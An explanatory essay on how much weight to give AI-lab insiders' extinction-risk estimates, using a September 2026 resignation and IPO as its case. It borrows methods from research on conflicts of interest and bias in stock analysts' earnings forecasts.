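# How much weight to give risk estimates from people who build AI

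## Why forecasts by people with a stake need checking

A few companies, known as AI labs, train the most capable AI systems. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the labs' employees and leaders (insiders) believe that the systems they are working towards could kill a large part of humanity, and some estimate the probability. Strictly, a risk estimate is the probability that AI causes a specified harm by a specified date. In everyday use, people usually talk more loosely about p(doom). Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

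People who build AI see the technology before anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them. But their salaries and careers, and often shares they own, depend on what investors, governments and the public think of AI. Investors have long had the same problem with stock analysts, and most of the available methods for dealing with it come from research on those analysts.

### September 2026

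On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects the posts that followed on X. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and did not resign, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far beyond human ability to pursue the goals its makers intend.

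Coxon reported what his colleagues believe and gave no probability, while Hubinger gave his own risk estimate, with an outcome and a date, though only as a lower bound.

Anthropic was then weeks away from its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from Axios, reports that most people saw Hubinger's post as either calculated fear marketing or a disastrous communications blunder. Some finance professionals held each view. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that talk of doom is what a company wants when it is courting investors (Peck 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the same talk could sink the sale (Duprey 2026, *Chamath Palihapitiya*).

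People cite Hubinger's job to argue both that his 10% estimate is too high and that it is too low. If frightening talk helps sell shares, employees have a motive to exaggerate, and the 10% is probably too high. If it makes shares harder to sell, they have a motive to keep quiet or shade their numbers down, and a figure that does get out is more likely to be too low. A motive is a reason to check the estimate, but here it doesn't show how far off the estimate is, or even in which direction.

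It is unlikely that anyone made up Hubinger's figure to market the share sale, because it was not new. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, has said 10% to 20%. People at the labs may still have had long-standing reasons to give such estimates or to avoid giving them.

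A large audience doesn't prove that a forecast is right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts more than 100 million views for Coxon's post against 6.1 million for a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Lichtenberg points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep running into it.

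Coxon had less to gain than most. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay six months before they own their shares, so he received no Anthropic equity. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so his warning may have benefited him financially if fear raises the value of AI companies. Giving up the Anthropic shares is decent evidence that he means what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he is right. A column in Fortune (2026) complained that he had not produced the "receipts".

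Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*), after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, the most ever (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Investors bought even though the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company's value closed the first day at about $1.76 trillion and had slipped towards $1 trillion by November 28 (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The record sale is weak evidence for the marketing theory, as is the slide for the blunder theory, because quarterly revenue growth had meanwhile slowed from 144% to 47%, and nobody can rerun the sale without Hubinger's post.

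### How stock analysts earn their keep

On the first day of trading, Coxon was outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters with more than 100 protesters. Another group of forecasters started covering the company the same day. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reports that the brokerage Needham rated the shares a "buy" and set a target price of $150, compared with the offering price of $83. Five firms had issued "buy" ratings by then, with an average target of about $116.

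Sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokers, issue these ratings along with forecasts of companies' earnings. The forecast that matters most for research is earnings per share, which is a company's profit over a quarter or a year divided by its number of shares. A share is a claim on future profits, so a higher forecast is a reason to pay more for it.

The analyst's employer makes much of its money from underwriting and from commissions on trades. When a company wants to sell new shares, it pays a bank to find buyers and to bear some of the risk that the shares won't sell. A company choosing between banks has reason to prefer one whose analyst rates it highly. An analyst whose employer has such business with the company is called an affiliated analyst. Commissions also favor optimism, because any client with cash can act on a favorable report, while an unfavorable one is mostly useful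 to clients who already own the shares. Francis, Chen and colleagues (2004), in *Security Analyst Independence*, find that both sources of income push forecasts upward, commissions especially. The firms that rated Anthropic on its first day had no part in the share sale, so the underwriting fee could not have swayed them, but they might still have hoped for commissions.

In April 2003 these suspicions led ten of the biggest investment banks to settle US government claims for about $1.4 billion, including $432.5 million to fund independent research. The banks also agreed to stop paying analysts for investment banking work.

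Many other experts have conflicts of interest, and stock analysts are the best-studied case because their forecasts can be checked. Most of them routinely forecast earnings per share, and within months, or a year or two at most, the company publishes the actual figure, calculated under agreed accounting rules and independently audited. The signed forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so an analyst who forecasts $2.10 when the company earns $2.00 has an error of plus 10 cents, and a positive error means the forecast was optimistic. Francis and colleagues subtract the forecast from the outcome instead, so optimistic forecasts have negative errors in their work. They describe 23 years of errors, from 1980 to 2002, but even with that much data, researchers still disagree about how optimistic the typical analyst is.

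Some of what analysts publish is harder to check. Francis and colleagues point out that a "buy" recommendation usually gives neither an exact expected return nor an exact date, and that a price target often has no date. Needham's $150 price target is therefore harder to score than a forecast of Anthropic's next quarterly profit. A p(doom) estimate with no date and no agreed meaning of "doom" is even harder to score.

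### Bias, noise, dishonesty and sincere error

People who accuse a forecaster of having a stake tend to treat several different accusations as one. Suppose a company earns exactly $2.00 a share every quarter, and four analysts follow it.

- Noise: Ann forecasts $2.10, then $1.90, then $2.05, then $1.95. Her errors cancel out.
- Bias: Ben forecasts $2.05 every time. His errors all lean the same way and never cancel.
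- Dishonesty: Carla expects $2.00 and publishes $2.10, because her bank hopes to underwrite the company's next share issue. Stating a forecast one does not believe in order to gain something is also called strategic distortion.
- Sincere error: Dev works at the same bank and has admired the company since before he joined. He expects $2.10, and he publishes $2.10.

Ben's forecasts are biased and Ann's are not, but Ben's miss by 5 cents on average and Ann's by 7.5. An investor who could use only one of them should choose Ben, especially after learning to subtract 5 cents from his forecasts. Francis and colleagues point out more generally that the least biased forecasts are not necessarily the most accurate.

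Carla and Dev are harder to tell apart because they publish the same number and miss by the same amount. An outsider can measure bias and noise from a series of errors, but can't tell from a published number whether the forecaster believes it. A US rule that took effect in April 2003 requires analysts to certify that their reports reflect their actual beliefs. Carla breaks this rule because she doesn't believe her number. Dev believes his, so he can sign honestly, but his readers lose as much money as hers.

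This matters for September 2026 because the insiders' replies to their critics were nearly all about honesty. Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, said he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo questioned whether they would still feel that way once the share sale had brought in its billions. It seems most likely that they are all sincere, which would rule out Carla's case but not Dev's. Dev's beliefs lean one way, perhaps because of the sort of person who takes such a job or the people he spends time with once he has it.

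### Where the comparison with analysts breaks down

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction the way investors score earnings forecasts. An analyst who follows twenty companies collects eighty quarterly results a year, but insiders who estimate the chance of extinction by 2036 are all forecasting one event. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it does not, the result teaches very little. Suppose one insider said 10%, another said 1%, and a reader finds them equally credible today. The first gave survival a probability of 0.90 and the second gave it 0.99, so if humanity survives to 2036, the reader should favor the second by 0.99 to 0.90, or about 52 to 48. Hinton, who has published a range himself, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

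People also disagree about whether a stake in AI pushes risk estimates up or down. A stock analyst's employer gains from optimistic forecasts through underwriting and commissions, so a researcher knows to look for excess optimism before opening the data. The dispute over Hubinger's post did not settle which kind of error to look for in AI risk estimates. Darren Jones, a British politician who wanted a treaty on superintelligence, wrote that opinion ran from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype", and argued that governments should act either way, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A politician may be able to choose a policy without knowing the direction of the bias, but someone correcting an estimate needs to know whether it is too high or too low.

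The pressure may differ even within one company. Anthropic's prospectus came out seven weeks after Hubinger's post. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) read it as "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Lawyers writing for securities regulators have a different audience and different things to lose than a researcher replying to a former colleague on X.

The last difficulty is that insiders may know more than outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that they should be taken seriously because they see models the public has not seen, but concedes that outsiders cannot validate their warnings. Analysts have also had private information, from company managers, but the next earnings report soon showed how good it was. A lab has no comparable duty to publish what its staff have seen. So if insiders' estimates are higher than outsiders',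 the gap might reflect bias or knowledge, and a reader who subtracts it as bias could be discarding the most useful information the insiders have.

Access to an AI company helps people judge some claims more than others. Coxon told CNN that he is scared of AI improving itself, rather than of anything current models can do, and no one has yet seen a system do this without human help. Hubinger's post discusses whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, which he is in a good position to know and an outside inspector with access to the company could check. His 10% estimate depends on how systems that nobody has built will behave, and working at Anthropic helps him much less with that.

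## Write down the estimate and the pressures on its author

Careless repetition can distort an estimate even before bias comes into it. Within two days of Hubinger's post, Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) had credited the number to Coxon and moved the deadline to 2030. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." That decade runs to September 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubled the risk by then.

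An estimate may also depend on a condition that its author left out. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger thinks current risks are low and the 10% applies to future AI "without proper safeguards". The sentence he posted has no such condition. If he did mean it that way, a reader who thinks there is an even chance that good safeguards arrive and work would put the overall risk at 5%, half the number in the headline.

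### What to record

A reader can avoid these mistakes by recording the speaker's exact words, the date, the event, the deadline, any conditions, the audience, and whether the answer was public or anonymous. Anything the speaker left out should be entered as "not stated". The date matters because people change their minds. *浏览破亿！Anthropic对齐负责人亲认：十年内AI灭绝人类概率超10%*, a story on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, reports that an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon has raised his p(doom) from under 1% to over 10%.

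Two more estimates are useful to compare with Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more in a video for the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate among 29 AI experts was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The institute defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

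| Who | Number | Event | Deadline | Conditions | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | not stated | the public, on X, under his own name |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | not stated | Axios, under his own name |
| Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | not stated | not stated | the public, through a safety nonprofit, under his own name |
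| AI experts in 2022 | 3% (median) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | not stated | researchers, who published group medians |

Without the table, Amodei looks more than twice as worried as his head of alignment science. But things could go really, really badly without anybody dying, for example if a dictator used AI to stay in power forever, so we can't tell from Amodei's 25% whether he thinks extinction is more or less likely than Hubinger does. People have nevertheless cited the number without its definition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and existential risk, groups Amodei with OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk as industry leaders whose p(doom) is about 10% to 25%.

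The tournament is the best evidence of how much the entries matter, because the same group answered several versions. Hadshar reports that the AI experts' median for extinction was 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, so the last figure was 150 times the first. Changing the event to the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period raised the 2100 figure from 3% to 12%. Conditions also had a large effect. After the tournament, about two dozen of the experts estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labor cheaply arrives by 2070. Their median was 6%, against 2% without the assumption, though part of that gap may be because the later question didn't define extinction.

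These differences between questions are common, and each is large enough to outweigh a disagreement between two insiders. Hadshar gives a similar warning about the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known 10% estimate for AI. Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, even without extinction, and his deadline is 2120.

The description of the event should include its cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of its standing panel of experts, forecasters gave separate probabilities for a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of humanity and for a catastrophe directly caused by AI. If a terrorist designed a virus with a chatbot's help, the resulting catastrophe might count under the first but not the second. Most insiders who give a p(doom) don't say whether they would count such a case.

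### "5%" and "1 in 15 million"

Even a complete record leaves out how the question was asked, which also influences the answer. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. A follow-up survey asked the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them ten examples. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

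The first answer fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. People rarely meet a percentage below 1 in daily life, so someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" may write 2%. Asked for odds, the same person thinks of lotteries and lightning and writes a tiny number. But the institute changed both the format and the list of examples, so the survey can't show how much each contributed. Asking for percentages after showing the same rare events would separate the two effects.

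It would be a mistake to conclude that Hubinger's 10% is really one in a million. Wording probably changes the answers of people who have argued about a number for years much less than the answers of people thinking about it for the first time. But wording still affects AI researchers' answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and deliberately varied their questions. For example, they asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was within 10, 20 or 50 years, and the other half how many years it would take to become 10%, 50% or 90% likely. These questions are logically the same, but for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first version and 17 in the second.

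A bigger gap appeared when Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks. With the two versions above combined, the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. They suggest, among other things, that respondents who thought through particular jobs, such as surgeon, became more cautious. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

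*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard discussion answered, beforehand, a question adapted from the one Grace and colleagues had used. The audience's median was around 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers Grace and colleagues had surveyed. But the audience had chosen to attend, the new question had an added remark about "unimpeded" development, the answers were in ranges, and more than two years had passed. No one can say how much of the gap each of these explains. The record of an insider's estimate should therefore include the question, if there was one. Hubinger chose both his format and the event he was estimating, which avoids an interviewer's influence but makes his number harder to compare with anyone else's.

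### Pressures on capability forecasts

Once the record is complete, a reader can ask what might have pushed the estimate up or down. It helps to consider capability forecasts (predictions of what AI will be able to do by a given date) separately, because the pressures on them are simpler.

Most financial incentives favor early dates for powerful AI. Investors pay for what they expect a lab's systems to do, and talented engineers want to work where they expect breakthroughs. An insider with shares gains when the lab attracts either group. Safety researchers also have a reason to expect powerful AI soon, since that would make their work more urgent.

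Some pressures favor late dates or silence. Insiders may not be free to mention something remarkable they saw an unreleased model do. A lab that wants to avoid new rules has reason not to tell lawmakers that its next system will be dangerous. Forecasting a near date also risks embarrassment, since everyone will be able to see in 2028 whether a forecast for that year was foolish. Someone who gives a probability of extinction runs much less of that risk.

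A risk estimate includes a forecast of AI capability. Suppose an insider under no pressure would give a 50% chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives within ten years, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone if it does. Multiplying these gives 5%. Now suppose excitement about the technology raises the 50% to 80%, while trust in colleagues working on safety lowers the 10% to 6%. The total is now 4.8%, almost the same, though both parts have changed a lot. An insider who gives both parts therefore tells a reader much more than one who gives only the total.

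### Andrew Ng's case that incentives favor alarm

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain who now runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, has argued that people who know AI well have good reasons to exaggerate its dangers. His letter in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* mentions SB-1047, a California AI safety bill from 2024. In it he makes several accusations:

- Labs that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who release open models that anyone can download.
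- Some entrepreneurs use the danger to interest investors, on the theory that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Alarm is a cheap way to get attention, and it lets a company or a politician play the savior.
- Strict rules create customers for anyone who sells help with following them.

Ng also describes a psychological process that doesn't require anyone to exaggerate on purpose. Someone says something mildly worried, gets praised for it, and says something stronger. After a few rounds, they feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said. This is the most useful part of the letter for judging sincere insiders because it explains how a person could come to believe an inflated number. The explanation applies equally to someone who has publicly called the danger ridiculous for ten years.

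Other people describe two pressures that Ng does not mention. Safety researchers get more funding, staff and computing power when their employers and donors think the risk is high. Colleagues also influence their estimates. On a team where everyone else says 20%, a person who says 0.1% has to explain why, and may start to wonder whether the others are right.

The usual answer to the point about funding is that safety research is a bad way to get rich. This is convincing for nonprofits but less so for the labs, where safety researchers, like other employees, may own valuable shares. But an engineer who wanted only the shares could work on products at the same company and never mention extinction, so the money doesn't explain why anyone would choose safety research instead.

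*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) notes that skeptics see the labs' own warnings as marketing that makes their products seem all-powerful. Some warnings may well work that way, but labs can advertise with test scores and satisfied customers, with less risk that senators will try to ban the product. Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to do roughly that. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) calls Hubinger's post a move that no public relations team would have approved. An unapproved post might still be the best advertising because it looks sincere, but an accidental benefit to the company would not be evidence that Hubinger raised his number to get it.

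Ng's point about regulation is stronger. A large lab can afford lawyers and test teams that a start-up can't, and a developer who has released an open model can't recall it if a regulator objects. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB-1047, which was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and the governor then vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition would be odd if its main reason for raising alarm were to burden small rivals. A rule that favors large labs also mostly benefits the company, and an individual researcher gains from it only through shares.

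A more general weakness in Ng's argument is that it works in the opposite direction too. AI developers also gain from seeming harmless, because people admire those who build wonderful tools more than those who endanger everybody. Ng largely accepts this. He writes that a particular person's motivations are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about policies on their merits. He also says that he leans strongly in favor of open models, and he is right to say so, since a teacher of AI developers has something to lose from heavy regulation too.

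### Reasons to give a lower number

In 华尔街见闻's translation of his post, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to seem sane in front of the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) likewise reports that some experts inside the labs privately fear a double-digit risk of extinction within a decade. If this is true, senior people's published estimates are lower than what they believe. But Coxon's evidence is second-hand, and because he had just resigned in protest, he would naturally remember the frightened conversations.

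Share value is the most obvious reason for calm. It is also the least certain, as the split among investors over Hubinger's post showed.

If an AI system hurts people, their lawyers will look for employees who predicted it, so a company has reason to discourage predictions. But a company that sells shares also has a legal reason to disclose dangers, because investors will find it harder to sue the company for hiding a danger it warned them about.

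Loyalty to an employer also affects estimates in small ways. The Jerusalem Post reports that current and former lab employees told Palisade that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. At most large companies, researchers need permission to give interviews, and a researcher who causes an awkward headline may not get permission again. A safety researcher may also soften a number for unselfish reasons. Senior managers will stop listening to the safety team if they see it as troublemakers, and a researcher who believes in the danger may care more about keeping the managers' attention than about speaking candidly on a podcast.

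Another pressure is the discomfort people feel when they help build something they think could kill everyone. The easy way to relieve it is to lower their estimate of the danger. They can also keep the estimate and justify the work, which seems to be common at Anthropic. According to Coxon, people there understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must do the work themselves. Someone with that belief can estimate the risk at 10% or even 30% and keep working, so it would be wrong to assume that this discomfort always lowers estimates.

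### OpenAI's exit agreements

Confidentiality terms can keep an estimate from appearing at all. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had promised. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, left without signing and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

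Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken away anyone's earned equity. Within days the company told former employees it would not take theirs, and released most of them from the promise. That June, thirteen current and former lab employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They asked the labs to stop using such agreements to silence concerns about risk and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. Anthropic, which had used non-disparagement terms with some departing employees, said in July it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

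California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids labs to punish employees for reporting catastrophic dangers. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to people inside the company. It therefore doesn't protect a pretraining researcher who posts a risk estimate on X.

Coxon's case suggests that the old threat has gone, because he accused OpenAI on X while he still owned shares in it. Under the terms Piper described, a former employee who had signed could have lost all their shares for one such post. So silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is very weak evidence that they were unworried, and silence since then is slightly stronger. Insiders still have ordinary duties to protect trade secrets, and these matter most for the evidence they would need to explain a high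 estimate.

### An imagined employee

Ruth, a safety researcher at a lab that has just gone public, owns shares that she can't sell until next year. On a podcast, under her own name, she says that AI will be able to do most of her job by 2029. She also says there is a 15% chance that it "ends in disaster". The interviewer asks what she means, and she says that AI kills everyone by 2040, whatever safeguards people adopt in the meantime. The record is now complete, and the pressures look like this:

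| Pressure on Ruth | Her 2029 forecast | Her 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Shares she can't yet sell | earlier | lower if alarm scares investors, higher if it attracts them |
| Her team's budget | earlier | higher |
| Teammates, most of whom say 20% or more | earlier | higher |
| The press office that approves her interviews | later | lower |
| Discomfort about her work | little effect | lower, unless she thinks her presence helps |
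| Having said 15% in public in 2024 | little effect | keeps it at 15% |

Most of the pressures on the 2029 forecast, including the financial one, favor an early date, so a reader has some grounds to suspect that 2029 is too soon.

Nothing similar is possible for the 15%. Suppose the upward pressures alone could raise Ruth's number by half, and the downward ones alone could cut it by a third. Without any pressure, she would have said 10% if only the upward ones mattered, 22.5% if only the downward ones did, and 15% if they cancel. The half and the third are invented, and counting two entries marked "higher" and two marked "lower" doesn't show how large the pressures are. A longer list of motives wouldn't help, but an anonymous staff survey with the same wording might. If Ruth answered 25% there, the pressure to sound calm in public would probably be the stronger one.

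## Measure bias in analysts' earnings forecasts

Stock analysts face pressures as mixed as Ruth's. Underwriting fees and commissions encourage high forecasts, but company managers want forecasts they can beat, and an analyst's own reputation depends on being right. You can't tell from these pressures which way the forecasts lean, so researchers compared hundreds of thousands of forecasts with the earnings that followed. Analysts with conflicts of interest mostly make near-term earnings forecasts similar to their rivals', but their growth forecasts and recommendations are more optimistic.

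### Errors as a percentage of the share price

The signed forecast error (forecast minus outcome) is in dollars per share. A ten-cent error is large for a company whose shares cost $5 but trivial for one whose shares cost $500, so researchers usually divide the error by the share price before they average across companies. Dividing by earnings gives absurd results when earnings are close to zero. Francis and colleagues give the example of an analyst who forecasts a profit of 2 cents a share for a company that then loses 5 cents. The 7-cent error is 350% of the forecast, but if the shares cost $10, it is only 0.7% of the price. Francis and colleagues use the price from ten trading days before the forecast, because the forecast itself may move the price.

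Suppose a company's shares cost $50. An affiliated analyst, whose bank is about to underwrite a share sale for the company, forecasts earnings of $2.40 a share this year. The other analysts' average forecast is $2.25. The company actually earns $2.10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated analyst's error | ($2.40 − $2.10) / $50 | 0.6% of price |
| Other analysts' error | ($2.25 − $2.10) / $50 | 0.3% of price |
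| Affiliated analyst's relative optimism | ($2.40 − $2.25) / $50 | 0.3% of price |

Half of the affiliated analyst's error is common to all the analysts, perhaps because a recession surprised them or because they all hoped for trading commissions. The other half, the relative optimism, is specific to the affiliated analyst.

Relative optimism doesn't depend on the outcome, because the company's actual earnings appear in both errors and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The affiliated analyst's forecast is 15 cents above the others whether the company earns $2.10 or $3. Anyone can therefore calculate relative optimism on the day of the forecast, and it is the only one of these measures that works for a forecast of human extinction. But it can't show who is right. If the company had earned $2.40, the affiliated analyst would have made no error, and relative optimism would still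 have been 0.3%.

### Horizon, average and peer group

One error could easily be bad luck, so researchers measure bias by averaging many errors, and they have to choose which ones. The horizon, meaning how far ahead the analyst is looking, makes a big difference. The 23 years of errors that Francis and colleagues describe come from almost 1.6 million forecasts of annual earnings:

| Forecast | Average error (% of price) | Average size of error, ignoring direction (% of price) | Forecasts that were too high |
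|---|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, in the last 90 days before the announcement | 1.6 | 2.2 | 61% |
| This year's earnings, all forecasts | 2.5 | 3.2 | 69% |
| Next year's earnings | 4.0 | 4.8 | 79% |
| Earnings for the year after next | 5.3 | 6.0 | 86% |

On a $50 share, the average forecast for the year after next was about $2.60 too high, and the average late forecast for the current year was about 80 cents too high. The errors were also more one-sided at longer horizons. If they had been pure noise, overestimates and underestimates would have roughly cancelled out, but the average error was 73% of the average absolute error for the latest forecasts and 88% for the most distant ones.

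A fair comparison uses forecasts made at about the same time. An affiliated analyst's forecast from March will usually look optimistic compared with an unaffiliated analyst's from November, even if the two would have agreed in any given month.

The direction of the measured bias can even depend on whether one uses the mean or the median. Agrawal and Chen (2012), in *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, examined about 172,000 forecasts of quarterly earnings, taking each analyst's latest forecast from the three months before the quarter ended. On a $50 share, the mean forecast was about 2 cents too high, while the median forecast was a little over a cent too low. More than half of the forecasts were slightly too low, and a minority were much too high. An investor who buys shares in every company that analysts cover should care about the mean, because the large misses lose money. The median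 is more useful for judging whether the typical analyst deliberately skews forecasts, because a few unforeseen disasters barely affect it.

How optimistic affiliated analysts appear also depends on how they are matched with their peers. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, paired each affiliated analyst's forecast with an unaffiliated analyst's forecast for the same company, issued within 60 days of it (a year for growth forecasts). The affiliated analysts forecast earnings growth 0.56 percentage points a year higher than the unaffiliated analysts did. An early version of a paper by Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000) on growth forecasts around share sales had a gap of about 4 points, but according to Lin and McNichols, the study did not match forecasts by company. Lin and McNichols suspect that affiliated analysts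 more often cover small companies, which tend to grow faster. If so, most of the 4-point gap comes from differences between the companies they cover.

Even in a perfectly matched pair, the unaffiliated analyst's bank may be hoping to underwrite the company's next share sale. Both forecasts would then be too high, and relative optimism would understate the bias. This effect is probably not large in Lin and McNichols's pairs, because companies tend to stay with the same bank. In their data, the lead underwriter of one sale led 65% of the company's later sales, so rival banks had less chance of winning them.

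### Earnings, growth and recommendations

Lin and McNichols studied public companies that sold more shares between 1989 and 1994. For each sale, they used the last forecast that the lead underwriter's analyst published beforehand, when the bank had most reason to please the company. They compared four things that analysts publish. Recommendations run from 1 for "strong buy" to 5 for "strong sell".

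| What the analyst publishes | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings (% of price) | 7.04 | 7.09 | 775 |
| Next year's earnings (% of price) | 9.88 | 9.80 | 745 |
| Annual earnings growth over five years (%) | 21.29 | 20.73 | 467 |
| Recommendation (1 to 5) | 1.74 | 2.10 | 436 |

On a $50 share, the affiliated analysts' forecasts were 2.5 cents lower for the current year and 4 cents higher for the next. Chance could easily explain both gaps. The gap in growth forecasts, 21.29% a year against 20.73%, is only just distinguishable from chance. It is also small, since five years of growth at the higher rate would leave a company's earnings only about 2% higher.

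The gap in recommendations is much too large to be due to chance. The underwriters' analysts rated 47% of the companies a "strong buy", against 37% for the unaffiliated analysts, and rated 0.7% a "sell" or "strong sell", against 5.8%. Investors seem to have taken a "hold" from an underwriter's analyst as worse news than a "hold" from an unaffiliated analyst, because share prices fell further after it.

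Some analysts' employers depend on underwriting shares far more than others, so Agrawal and Chen measured the size of the conflict of interest, not just whether it existed. American brokerage firms must file annual accounts with the securities regulator, and many of these accounts show how much revenue comes from investment banking and how much from trading commissions. Agrawal and Chen matched these accounts with forecasts that about 3,000 analysts made between 1994 and 2003.

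The size of an analyst's conflict of interest, whether from investment banking or commissions, made no measurable difference to the bias or accuracy of quarterly forecasts. The same was true for technology stocks and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s, where the temptation should have been strongest. The large sample makes this better evidence than most null results. Among analysts who followed the same company in the same quarter, one at a firm that earned all its money from investment banking would have forecast earnings per share less than a cent lower, for a $50 share, than one at a firm that earned none from it. The margin of error is about 2 cents either way, so a large effect is unlikely.

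Agrawal and Chen got a different result for forecasts of earnings growth over the next three to five years. These were about 0.8 percentage points a year higher at firms at the upper quartile of dependence on commissions than at firms at the lower quartile. The median growth forecast was 16% a year, so an extra 0.8 points would raise a company's forecast earnings after five years by about 4%. Dependence on investment banking was not linked to higher growth forecasts across the whole sample. When Agrawal and Chen looked at technology companies separately, both kinds of conflict went with higher growth forecasts. They found neither link among the other companies.

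Some growth forecasts are so high that 0.8 points hardly matters. According to *Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, one in ten five-year forecasts at the end of 1999 was for growth of 40% a year or more, which would multiply a company's earnings by more than five. Dechow and colleagues note that the highest growth forecasts tend to have the largest errors. They compared forecasts made around share sales with the growth that followed, and found that analysts in general were too optimistic and the lead underwriters' analysts were the most optimistic. These analysts forecast higher growth for companies that paid their bank more.

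This optimism cost investors money. It was already well known that a company's shares tend to underperform in the five years after it sells new ones. Dechow and colleagues found that the worst results followed the highest growth forecasts by affiliated analysts, and that the underperformance disappeared once they accounted for overoptimism about growth.

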